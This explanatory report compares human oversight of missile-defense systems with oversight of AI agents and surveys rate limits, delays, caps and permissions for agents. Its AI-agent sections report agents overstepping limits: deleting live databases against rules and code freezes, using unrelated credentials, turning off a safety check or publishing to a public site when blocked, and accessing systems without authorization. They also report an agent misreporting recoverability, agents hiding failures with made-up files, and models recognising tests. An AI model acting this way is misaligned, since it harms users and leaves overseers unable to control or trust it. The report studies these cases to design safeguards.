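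*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a track is either a friendly jet with two people aboard or a missile that would kill 38, firing saves lives on average when the chance that it is a missile is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent. A crew that wanted only to save lives would fire at a track with a 10 percent chance of being a missile, even though nine out of ten such shots would be at friendly jets. If the track is either an airliner with 300 people aboard or a missile that would kill 100, the crew should hold its fire unless it is at least 75 percent sure that the track is a missile.

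The formula leaves out a lot, including the chances that the interceptor misses or that another battery stops the missile. It still shows that a careful person with good judgment will sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft. Stricter approval rules raise the threshold for firing, which protects pilots but puts people on the ground at greater risk. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence, or time for the track to change in a way that reveals what it is, and another officer looking at the same screen adds little of either.

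### USS Vincennes

Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent of Patriot, links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, one of the first Aegis ships, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the nearly 300 people aboard.

The crew decided to fire even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system had given them correct information that the aircraft was civilian and climbing after takeoff. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would have looked much more like an attack.

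The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation, the reverse of the Patriot crews' excessive trust. That may overstate how deliberately the crew disregarded the system. Kahn and colleagues also write that the crew did not seem to recognize what the system was showing, and people under extreme stress can misread a display without distrusting it.

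Better automation would not have corrected this mistake, because the data were already good. A rule that made the computer check whether the aircraft was climbing before allowing a launch might have prevented it, but could have blocked a launch at a real attacker that was climbing.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that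 action at several levels could have prevented it.

The equipment that should have identified the jets was unreliable. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked poorly for weeks and failed completely for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times. The cruiser's IFF system also failed intermittently. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and had labeled the two jets "unknown."

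The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment often fails to pick up friendly replies. Suppose there are 100 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and a missile never replies. If the equipment misses one friendly reply in 1,000, a silent track is ten times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If it misses half of them, a silent track is 50 times as likely to be friendly. A crew that thinks its equipment rarely misses a reply, when it actually misses half, may reason correctly and still fire on a friendly aircraft.

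The crew of the first jet watched the missile change course toward them and ejected just before it hit. The cruiser fired at the second jet about a minute later. Its pilot used the afterburners to speed away, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone reports that other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but an order after five minutes could protect only aircraft that the cruiser had not yet fired at.

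The cruiser was in charge of the strike group's air defense, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. The Navy relieved the cruiser's captain in January 2025. It also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships, and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The captain's approval was the last safeguard against a technical problem that the Navy had not recognized across its fleet, and the captain had little reliable information to catch the error.

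Two more cases followed in 2026. In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. A US official later told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistakenly fired three missiles at them, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

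On December 4, an American F-16 crashed after what the US military calls "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Associated Press, *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*, 2026). Everyone aboard the four aircraft survived. The investigation continues.

### Firing rules set in advance

Aegis crews can make some of their decisions before an attack begins. They do this with what the Navy calls doctrines, rules that tell the computer what to do with a track that meets certain conditions. Kahn and colleagues compare them with Patriot's modes:

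| Task left to the computer | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | Separate rules for sending IFF queries within a chosen area, assigning identities, and hiding false tracks such as weather | Automatic identification mode |
| Picking out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic mode |

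The crew can activate the identification rules separately or together, so the computer can send IFF queries while sailors still judge each track themselves. Under Auto-Special, the ship fires without further approval at threats that meet the set parameters, although a sailor can still halt the engagement.

A crew could reduce mistaken shootdowns by setting limits on automatic fire hours in advance, when there is time to debate them. Suppose the crew expects sea-skimming missiles from a hostile coast to the east. It could allow automatic fire only at objects that come from that direction, fly lower than 200 feet and faster than 500 knots, and head straight for the ship. A climbing airliner would soon be too high to match, and a jet slowing to land on a carrier would be too slow. But the rule would also exclude missiles that approached from the west or dived from high altitude, so the crew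 would have to handle those itself.

The Army and Navy have used these similar tools differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several officers and enlisted sailors to identifying a track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF may malfunction and advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. If there is no time for that, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

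That last instruction undoes much of the benefit of having people decide. The sailors are most likely to need their own judgment when time is short and the IFF has failed, but the manual prescribes a fixed response for that situation. The response is defensible if the contact is probably a missile and the ship has hundreds of people aboard, but dangerous if most of the aircraft nearby are friendly.

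Kahn and colleagues conclude that both services' approaches carry risk. Their study came out in November 2024, a month before the Navy had a second prominent failure, on the Gettysburg. These few accidents can't show which approach is safer, because the Army and Navy faced different threats and no one has counted how many friendly aircraft each could have shot down.

### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and against what to activate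 the weapon.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. The people who authorize or operate such weapons must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

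Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before its development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised ones that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks that involve more missiles than the defenders can handle or leave very little time to respond. Aegis under Auto-Special fits that description when a ship is defending itself.

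The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

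Critics can reasonably ask what "appropriate" means. Hawley makes the same objection to an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defense systems, which no one ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station." But the flexibility of "appropriate" is useful in practice, because a rule that someone must approve every shot could disable missile defense, as the Air Force's order did in 2003.

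On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

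In April 2026, the military approved separate targeting guidance that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems," according to the guidance, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

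### How much control should operators have?

The Defense Science Board task force wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Its argument suits the conditions in Iraq, where operators faced few enough missiles to consider each one, although they had little time.

Hawley doubts that operators can reliably use such control. He describes systems like Patriot as being in the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, a term from the design researcher Donald Norman. These systems are not reliable enough to run without operators, but they leave operators with so little to do that they are poorly prepared to step in. He therefore expects occasional mistaken shootdowns no matter how conscientious the crews are.

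The Army's experience since 2003 supports at least part of this view. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. According to Hawley, operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient, and crews kept making similar mistakes in tests.

This evidence leaves open whether people can supervise such a system, since the Army never gave its crews the preparation Hawley thinks they need. He recommends practice on difficult, ambiguous cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. He also points to organizations that operate dangerous equipment with few accidents, such as nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control centers, where people stay alert to small signs of trouble. He admits this alertness is hard to sustain.

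Hawley nevertheless supports a high level of automation against saturation attacks. If 12 missiles arrive within one minute and a crew needs 15 seconds to decide on each, it can decide on only four. Even if the crew took half as long, it would not get to four of the missiles. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the system and intervene too often could also let missiles through.

With so many real missiles in the air, friendly aircraft would also make up a smaller share of the targets than they did in Iraq. But the computer can still misclassify a track, and at that speed no one is likely to correct the mistake. That is a reason to limit automatic fire to certain types of threat, an area closed to friendly aircraft, and the duration of the attack.

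Someone then has to decide when to start and end automatic fire. This is a better use of human judgment than approving a dozen launches in a minute, because a commander can consult flight plans and warn pilots beforehand. But officers can lose track of which mode the system is in, as the Patriot tactical director apparently did in April 2003. An automatic mode that switched itself off after a set period would reduce that danger, although it might switch off during an attack.

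Such limits are harder to set when friendly aircraft have to fly through the defended area. The Gettysburg was protecting the carrier on which the Super Hornets were about to land, so its crew could not treat everything that approached as hostile. Limits on speed and height might have distinguished a landing jet from a cruise missile, but only if the ship's radar was tracking the jet accurately.

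## How do AI agents differ from trading algorithms, autopilots and missile batteries?

A missile battery does only a few things, and its designers could list them all, so people can limit its automatic fire by height, speed and direction. Similarly, a trading program sends and cancels orders, and an autopilot moves the control surfaces. An AI agent carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, and it may take steps that nobody listed.

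In most current agents, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one. A coding agent may read a company's files, change some of them, run tests and install the result on a live website. Its user describes the goal in ordinary words and leaves the steps to the agent.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that people can set an AI system's bounds when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They think these assumptions may work for many conventional AI systems but not for agents that act and adapt on their own.

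### Speed and numbers

Agents are slow by the standards of trading, where firms win races by a few microseconds. Someone watching a single agent closely could read many of its actions as they happened. But agents can work for hours, and a company can run many of them at once. Fortune (2025) reported that one model, Claude Opus 4, had written code on its own for nearly seven hours. An agent that took one action every ten seconds for seven hours would take 2,520 actions. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds judging each one would need 21 hours.

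According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Agents also produce too much work for people to review by hand afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the AI company searched for models that had reached the open internet during tests. At one minute per transcript, a search by hand would have taken about 8 million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people.

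### What people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can put its user in the loop by asking permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the software asked each tester to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6 percent) refused.

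Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that drop, but it can't explain why testers missed about 83 percent at the start. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a company's data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when it replaced most of these requests with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

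Many users also turn off some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a request. These users are on the loop at best, and only if they are watching.

People examine plans more critically than single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Plans may be easier to judge, although users may also reject them over matters of taste. But an agent can depart from an approved plan when something unexpected happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

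Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." The person checking an agent is usually the one who wants the work finished. Its plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can properly review them, so approval becomes a habit. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent may also lose the skill they need to judge it.

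They add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which could lead users to check even less carefully.

Anthropic's figures support the claim about habitual approval. The evidence for lost skills is weaker, because Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and some of the studies they cite concern other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They suggest that the training loop is possible but have not measured it.

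A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. Mitchell and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Someone who believes a bad search result can still reconsider before acting on it, but an agent may have acted by the time its user has doubts.

### How long mistakes go unnoticed

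In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody, including the agent, was supposed to change anything. The agent wrote afterwards that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds," according to Fortune.

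Posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) suggest that Lemkin discovered the loss on returning for a new session, so the exact delay is unknown. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

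The timing of a second case is better documented. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an agent from the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database.

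PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes, Crane had noticed it and alerted Railway's chief executive. That quick response could still have taken more than 60 times as long as the deletion. Even someone watching the agent would have had only nine seconds to respond.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway eventually recovered the database, Abdelwahab said in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a statement on the company's website.

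One action did nearly all the damage at PocketOS, as in a mistaken missile launch. A faster response could have shortened the disruption but would not have prevented the deletion.

Other mistakes stay hidden much longer because they set off no alarm and cause no immediate loss. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test on randomly selected web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered the mistake 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

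The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. But the police called the delay unacceptable, and a more believable tip could have wasted investigators' time for weeks before anyone learned where it came from. Anthropic also had to look back through its records to find more serious cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's review of test transcripts revealed unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

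### Four conditions for correcting a machine

The safeguards in trading, aviation and air defense depend on features of the machines and their surroundings that AI agents may not share, four of which matter most.

| | Trading algorithms | Autopilots | Missile batteries | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every action pass one gateway? | Yes, if the firm puts its checks at the last point before orders leave | Yes, the flight controls | Yes, the launchers | Often not, because an agent can reach the same system by several routes |
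| Does a simple measured quantity signal danger? | Usually: price, order count or total position | Usually: height, bank or angle of attack, if the sensors work | Only partly, because friendly aircraft can resemble missiles | Seldom, because the danger depends on context |
| Is there a safe state? | Nearly, but the firm keeps its positions | No, someone has to keep flying | Not during an attack | Often, unless the agent stops halfway through a change |
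| Can people undo completed actions? | Sometimes, if an exchange cancels the trades | Usually, if there is enough height left to recover | No, apart from a brief chance to abort a missile in flight | It varies from easy to impossible |

An agent's language model cannot delete a file by itself. It produces a command, and other software runs it. That software seems a natural place for a person to check commands, and Claude Code's permission requests appear there. But one short command can start a long program that the agent has just written, so a person who sees only the command may approve hundreds of actions without knowing what they are.

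The systems that agents use may also accept commands through several channels, with different safeguards on each. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The PocketOS agent used Railway's API, which lets programs control the service directly, and there the deletion was immediate, with no option to undo it. Knight Capital's order checks had a similar gap.

The agent got in with a digital key it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane says Railway gave all such keys full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered keys with narrower permissions, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

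AI agents' lack of a simple danger signal is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 means the same thing to every exchange, but the same command from an agent can be routine or disastrous. Uploading code to a company's private storage is ordinary work, while uploading it to a public site may reveal trade secrets. Deleting a database may be what the user wanted if it is a test database.

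Whether an AI agent's action is acceptable often depends on what the user agreed to, which no instrument measures. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic checker had let through and found that in most cases the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes to a program has not clearly given it permission to overwrite the program's history.

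Simple counts can still help catch some agent mistakes. A count could have caught an agent that, according to Anthropic, tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, but it would not have caught the single deletion at PocketOS.

People can also find useful measures for narrow tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A minimum price would have prevented those losses. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a later version, the system ordered live fish, which a minimum price would not have stopped.

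AI agents are generally easier to stop safely than aircraft or missile batteries. If a coding agent stops while editing a draft, the unfinished draft usually harms no one. Stopping is riskier when the agent is changing a live system. If it stops halfway through converting a company's records to a new format, for example, the company's software may be unable to read either half. Stopping an agent may also interrupt a service that customers depend on from minute to minute.

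A safe state is useful only if the agent stops. The code freeze at Replit was meant to keep everything unchanged, but it was only an instruction, and nothing enforced it. Two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

Whether people can undo an agent's actions depends on what it did. Programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code, so they can review and reverse an agent's edits. But once an agent has published a password, no one can make it secret again. Recovering deleted data helps, but it doesn't undo the disruption to a rental firm that has spent a morning without its bookings.

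People also have to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. A 48-hour undo period would have been long enough at PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but it would be too short for a mistake that stayed hidden for 72 days.

### Agents can reason about their limits

An AI agent can treat a limit as a problem to solve on the way to its goal. An autopilot that reaches its maximum bank angle does not look for another way to turn, and a faulty trading program like Knight's only repeats what its code prescribes. Human traders do anticipate limits, as investors in China did in 2016 when they rushed to sell before trading halted.

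In one example from Anthropic, a safety check stopped an agent from installing new software, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. In another case, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site. The company calls this behavior "persistence," according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Similarly, when the PocketOS agent's login details failed, it used a key meant for something else.

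None of these agents needed a hostile motive. An agent is often useful because it finds another way to finish a task, such as by getting around a broken link or a missing file. But it may not distinguish an accidental obstacle from a deliberate one.

Written rules are a particularly weak kind of limit. The hard limits on an Airbus normally hold even if the pilot tries to exceed them. A rule in an agent's instructions is only text that influences what the model does next, and Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing." The PocketOS agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and when Crane later asked it to explain what it had done, it listed the rules it had broken.

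That list shows that the agent could reproduce its rules, but it is poor evidence of why the agent broke them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasons do not always match the causes of its actions.

Abdelwahab argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. Railway had some reason to emphasize the agent's part in the deletion. People do not always stop either; Knight's staff spread their router's fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it.

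An agent can also justify its actions, for example by writing that an action is safe because the user approved something similar earlier. The explanation may be persuasive even if it is wrong, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic checker. A human supervisor usually sees them and may rely on them because checking the action itself takes longer.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what its supervisor will not inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. In support, they cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files. The research does not show that agents commonly plan around their supervisors, but autopilots cannot do so at all.

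Reasoning also makes agents harder to test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false police tip. In three kinds of extreme scenario that tested for behavior such as blackmail, the model often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to report the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind. Because an agent may recognize a test, which an autopilot cannot do, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of what it will do in use.

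## Can the actions of AI agents be slowed or limited in advance?

People can limit an AI agent's speed and actions in advance, even when they cannot predict from tests what it will do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that humans cannot realistically review each automated action at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

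Most of these limits have a counterpart in trading, aviation or air defense. There is much less evidence of how well they work on AI agents, and some of the best evidence comes from a simulated market.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. EU rules already make trading firms limit the number of messages they send. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends hard limits on how often an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it consumes in total.

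The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. Some agents can start sub-agents, so a limit of ten actions a minute per agent allows 200 a minute in total once the first agent has started 19 others. Reid and colleagues therefore also want to cap the number of sub-agents and their combined use of a service.

An organization can also tie an agent's speed to what its reviewers can handle. Under this proposal, it sets a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracks how long requests wait and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If the workload goes over the maximum, the organization has to slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can judge 120 an hour, so two reviewers could just keep up with an agent limited to 240 actions an hour. The proposal is close to Bainbridge's early argument for pacing.

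The framework acknowledges that thresholds are hard to choose. For resources that many agents share, it recommends keeping the threshold secret so that agents cannot plan around it. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which may be one reason for the magnet effect. But a secret threshold could interrupt a well-behaved agent halfway through a task that it would have planned differently if it had known the limit.

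Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated what happens when agents trade at different speeds. A large sale by another trader pushed the price down 9.2 percent. With 400 agents that each made a decision every four minutes, the fall grew to 17.3 percent. With a decision every minute, it reached 35.9 percent, because the agents sold again before other traders could absorb the first sales. Slowing the agents roughly halved the fall, but even the slower agents made it nearly twice as large as the original 9.2 percent.

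Spreading out the agents' decisions also helped. After a fake news story, 400 agents on the same four-minute cycle crashed the market in every run. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, they crashed it in 13 percent of runs. But 600 agents with their own cycles still crashed it in 97 percent of runs, so spreading out the decisions mainly raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

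### Delays before an action takes effect

IEX's speed bump is far too short for a person to intervene. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give companies, regulators and other agents more time to respond. For example, a delay would slow a cycle in which thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer at once, the insurer raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one, which does the same.

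One proposal for deals between organizations is a clearance period, during which either side can still cancel. In the proposal's example, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, before the negotiations, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A clearance period would let the company cancel that deal. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented it, so a spending limit is only reliable if the system checks it at that point.

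A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending action and can cancel it, and if the action has no effect in the meantime. For example, a delay on a hardware order does not help if the supplier ships the hardware immediately. The framework includes no test of such delays, but some companies already use them. Railway, for instance, delayed deletions on its website.

### Holding one action while other work continues

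A system can also hold a single risky action and let the agent continue with everything that does not depend on it. Citigroup's trading systems similarly suspended some of the mistaken orders in 2022 but kept executing others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a scheme in which actions beyond an agent's authority wait in a queue for approval. If such an action cannot wait, the agent may not take it.

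Suppose an agent updating a company's software tries to delete an old database. The system could hold the deletion for human review while the agent writes documentation and tests the new version on a copy. Because the agent can keep working, the reviewer is under less pressure to approve the deletion quickly.

It is hard to know which steps are independent, especially if the agent changes its plan as it works. The held action can also become out of date. Someone might start using the old database again before a reviewer approves its deletion, so the system should check the conditions again before it acts.

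### Caps outside the model

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have limits, and the equivalent for an AI agent is a cap on the money it may spend or the number of records it may change, enforced by software that the language model cannot alter. Wang and Saxena's example is a rule against putting more than 2 percent of a portfolio into a new position. They want loss limits to use the broker's own data instead of anything the model has read, because an attacker could plant false figures in a news story or web page.

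Refunds are a good example of how caps and delays work together. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service agents that process refunds among the common uses of AI agents. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* reports that some poorly designed service agents have already offered disproportionate refunds.

Suppose an agent can issue one refund every ten seconds, and the payment system accepts refunds of up to $2,000. A reviewer checks every 30 minutes and, on finding a problem, stops the agent and cancels any refunds that are still pending. In the worst case, a fault starts just after a check and every refund is wrong and as large as possible. The agent issues 180 refunds before the next check:

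180 × $2,000 = $360,000

The company could cap each refund at $100, cap total refunds at $1,000 in any 60 minutes, or delay each payment by 45 minutes. The last column of the table is for the case where the reviewer misses the fault at the first check and catches it at the second.

| Limits | Largest loss if caught after 30 minutes | Largest loss if caught after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $360,000 | $720,000 |
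| $100 per refund | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| $1,000 in any 60 minutes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 45-minute delay | $0 | $180,000 |
| All three | $0 | $1,000 |

The delay prevents the whole loss if the reviewer catches the fault at the first check, because the company has not yet paid any refunds. It works much less well if the reviewer misses the fault or the delay is shorter than the time between checks. With a ten-minute delay, the company would already have paid the first 20 minutes of refunds, or $240,000, by the first check.

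The hourly cap is more dependable because it works even if the reviewer is asleep. With the $100 cap also in place, the agent reaches the hourly cap after ten refunds, in less than two minutes, and the system can alert the reviewer immediately. But if the count reset at the start of each hour, a fault at 1:50 could cost $1,000 before 2:00 and another $1,000 just after.

All three limits affect honest customers too. A company that normally pays 20 refunds an hour, averaging $30, would spend $600 an hour and rarely reach the cap. If it recalled a product, it would reach the cap quickly and many customers would have to wait. A person would also have to handle every refund above $100.

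### Trading agents without hard limits

Many published designs for trading agents lack such caps. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs in which a language model analyzes news or prices and chooses trades. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, takes more than four minutes to make a decision.

Seven of the 15 teams have released their code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a value that the model writes in its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

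Rule 15c3-5 and the EU's RTS 6 require hard limits of this kind for conventional trading algorithms. These rules apply to brokers and trading firms, and none of the released code can place a real order, so the designs alone do not break them. But TradingAgents has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone can connect it to a brokerage account. The broker would still have to check the orders, but its limits might be far above what one investor can afford to lose.

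People outside the financial industry can also build such systems quickly. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using a coding agent to build a platform that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. The platform includes risk management, but no regulator required it.

To estimate how much harm a lack of limits could cause, Wang and Saxena gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google 300 shares in a company and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time, and the OpenAI model sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved the same way. The table shows the average maximum price drop with agents based on the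 DeepSeek model.

| | Fake news story | Crash started by another seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no limits | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents with an automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The hard limits stopped each agent from holding more than 300 shares and from trading after a 3 percent loss. They worked well in the second case but less well after the fake story, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze made up for this by blocking new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall.

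The effect of a limit depends on what agents do when they reach it. When the simulated agents sold their shares after a 3 percent loss instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents over their limits. Stop-loss orders had the same weakness in the 2010 Flash Crash.

All the agents in the simulation traded a single stock in a fairly thin market. Real investors would hold many different stocks, so the results are better evidence of how such a crash could happen than of how likely it is. They also suggest that exchanges' existing safeguards might not help. A simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading after the fake story, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the price band moved down with them.

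### Narrow permissions

AI agents can be limited in advance by caps on how much they may do and permissions that restrict what kinds of things they may do. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright compare such limits to automated controls that prevent a pilot's unsafe actions. In *How To Approach Governance of AI Agents*, Medeiros, Roosa and Tang argue that fixed rules written in advance should govern which services an agent can reach.

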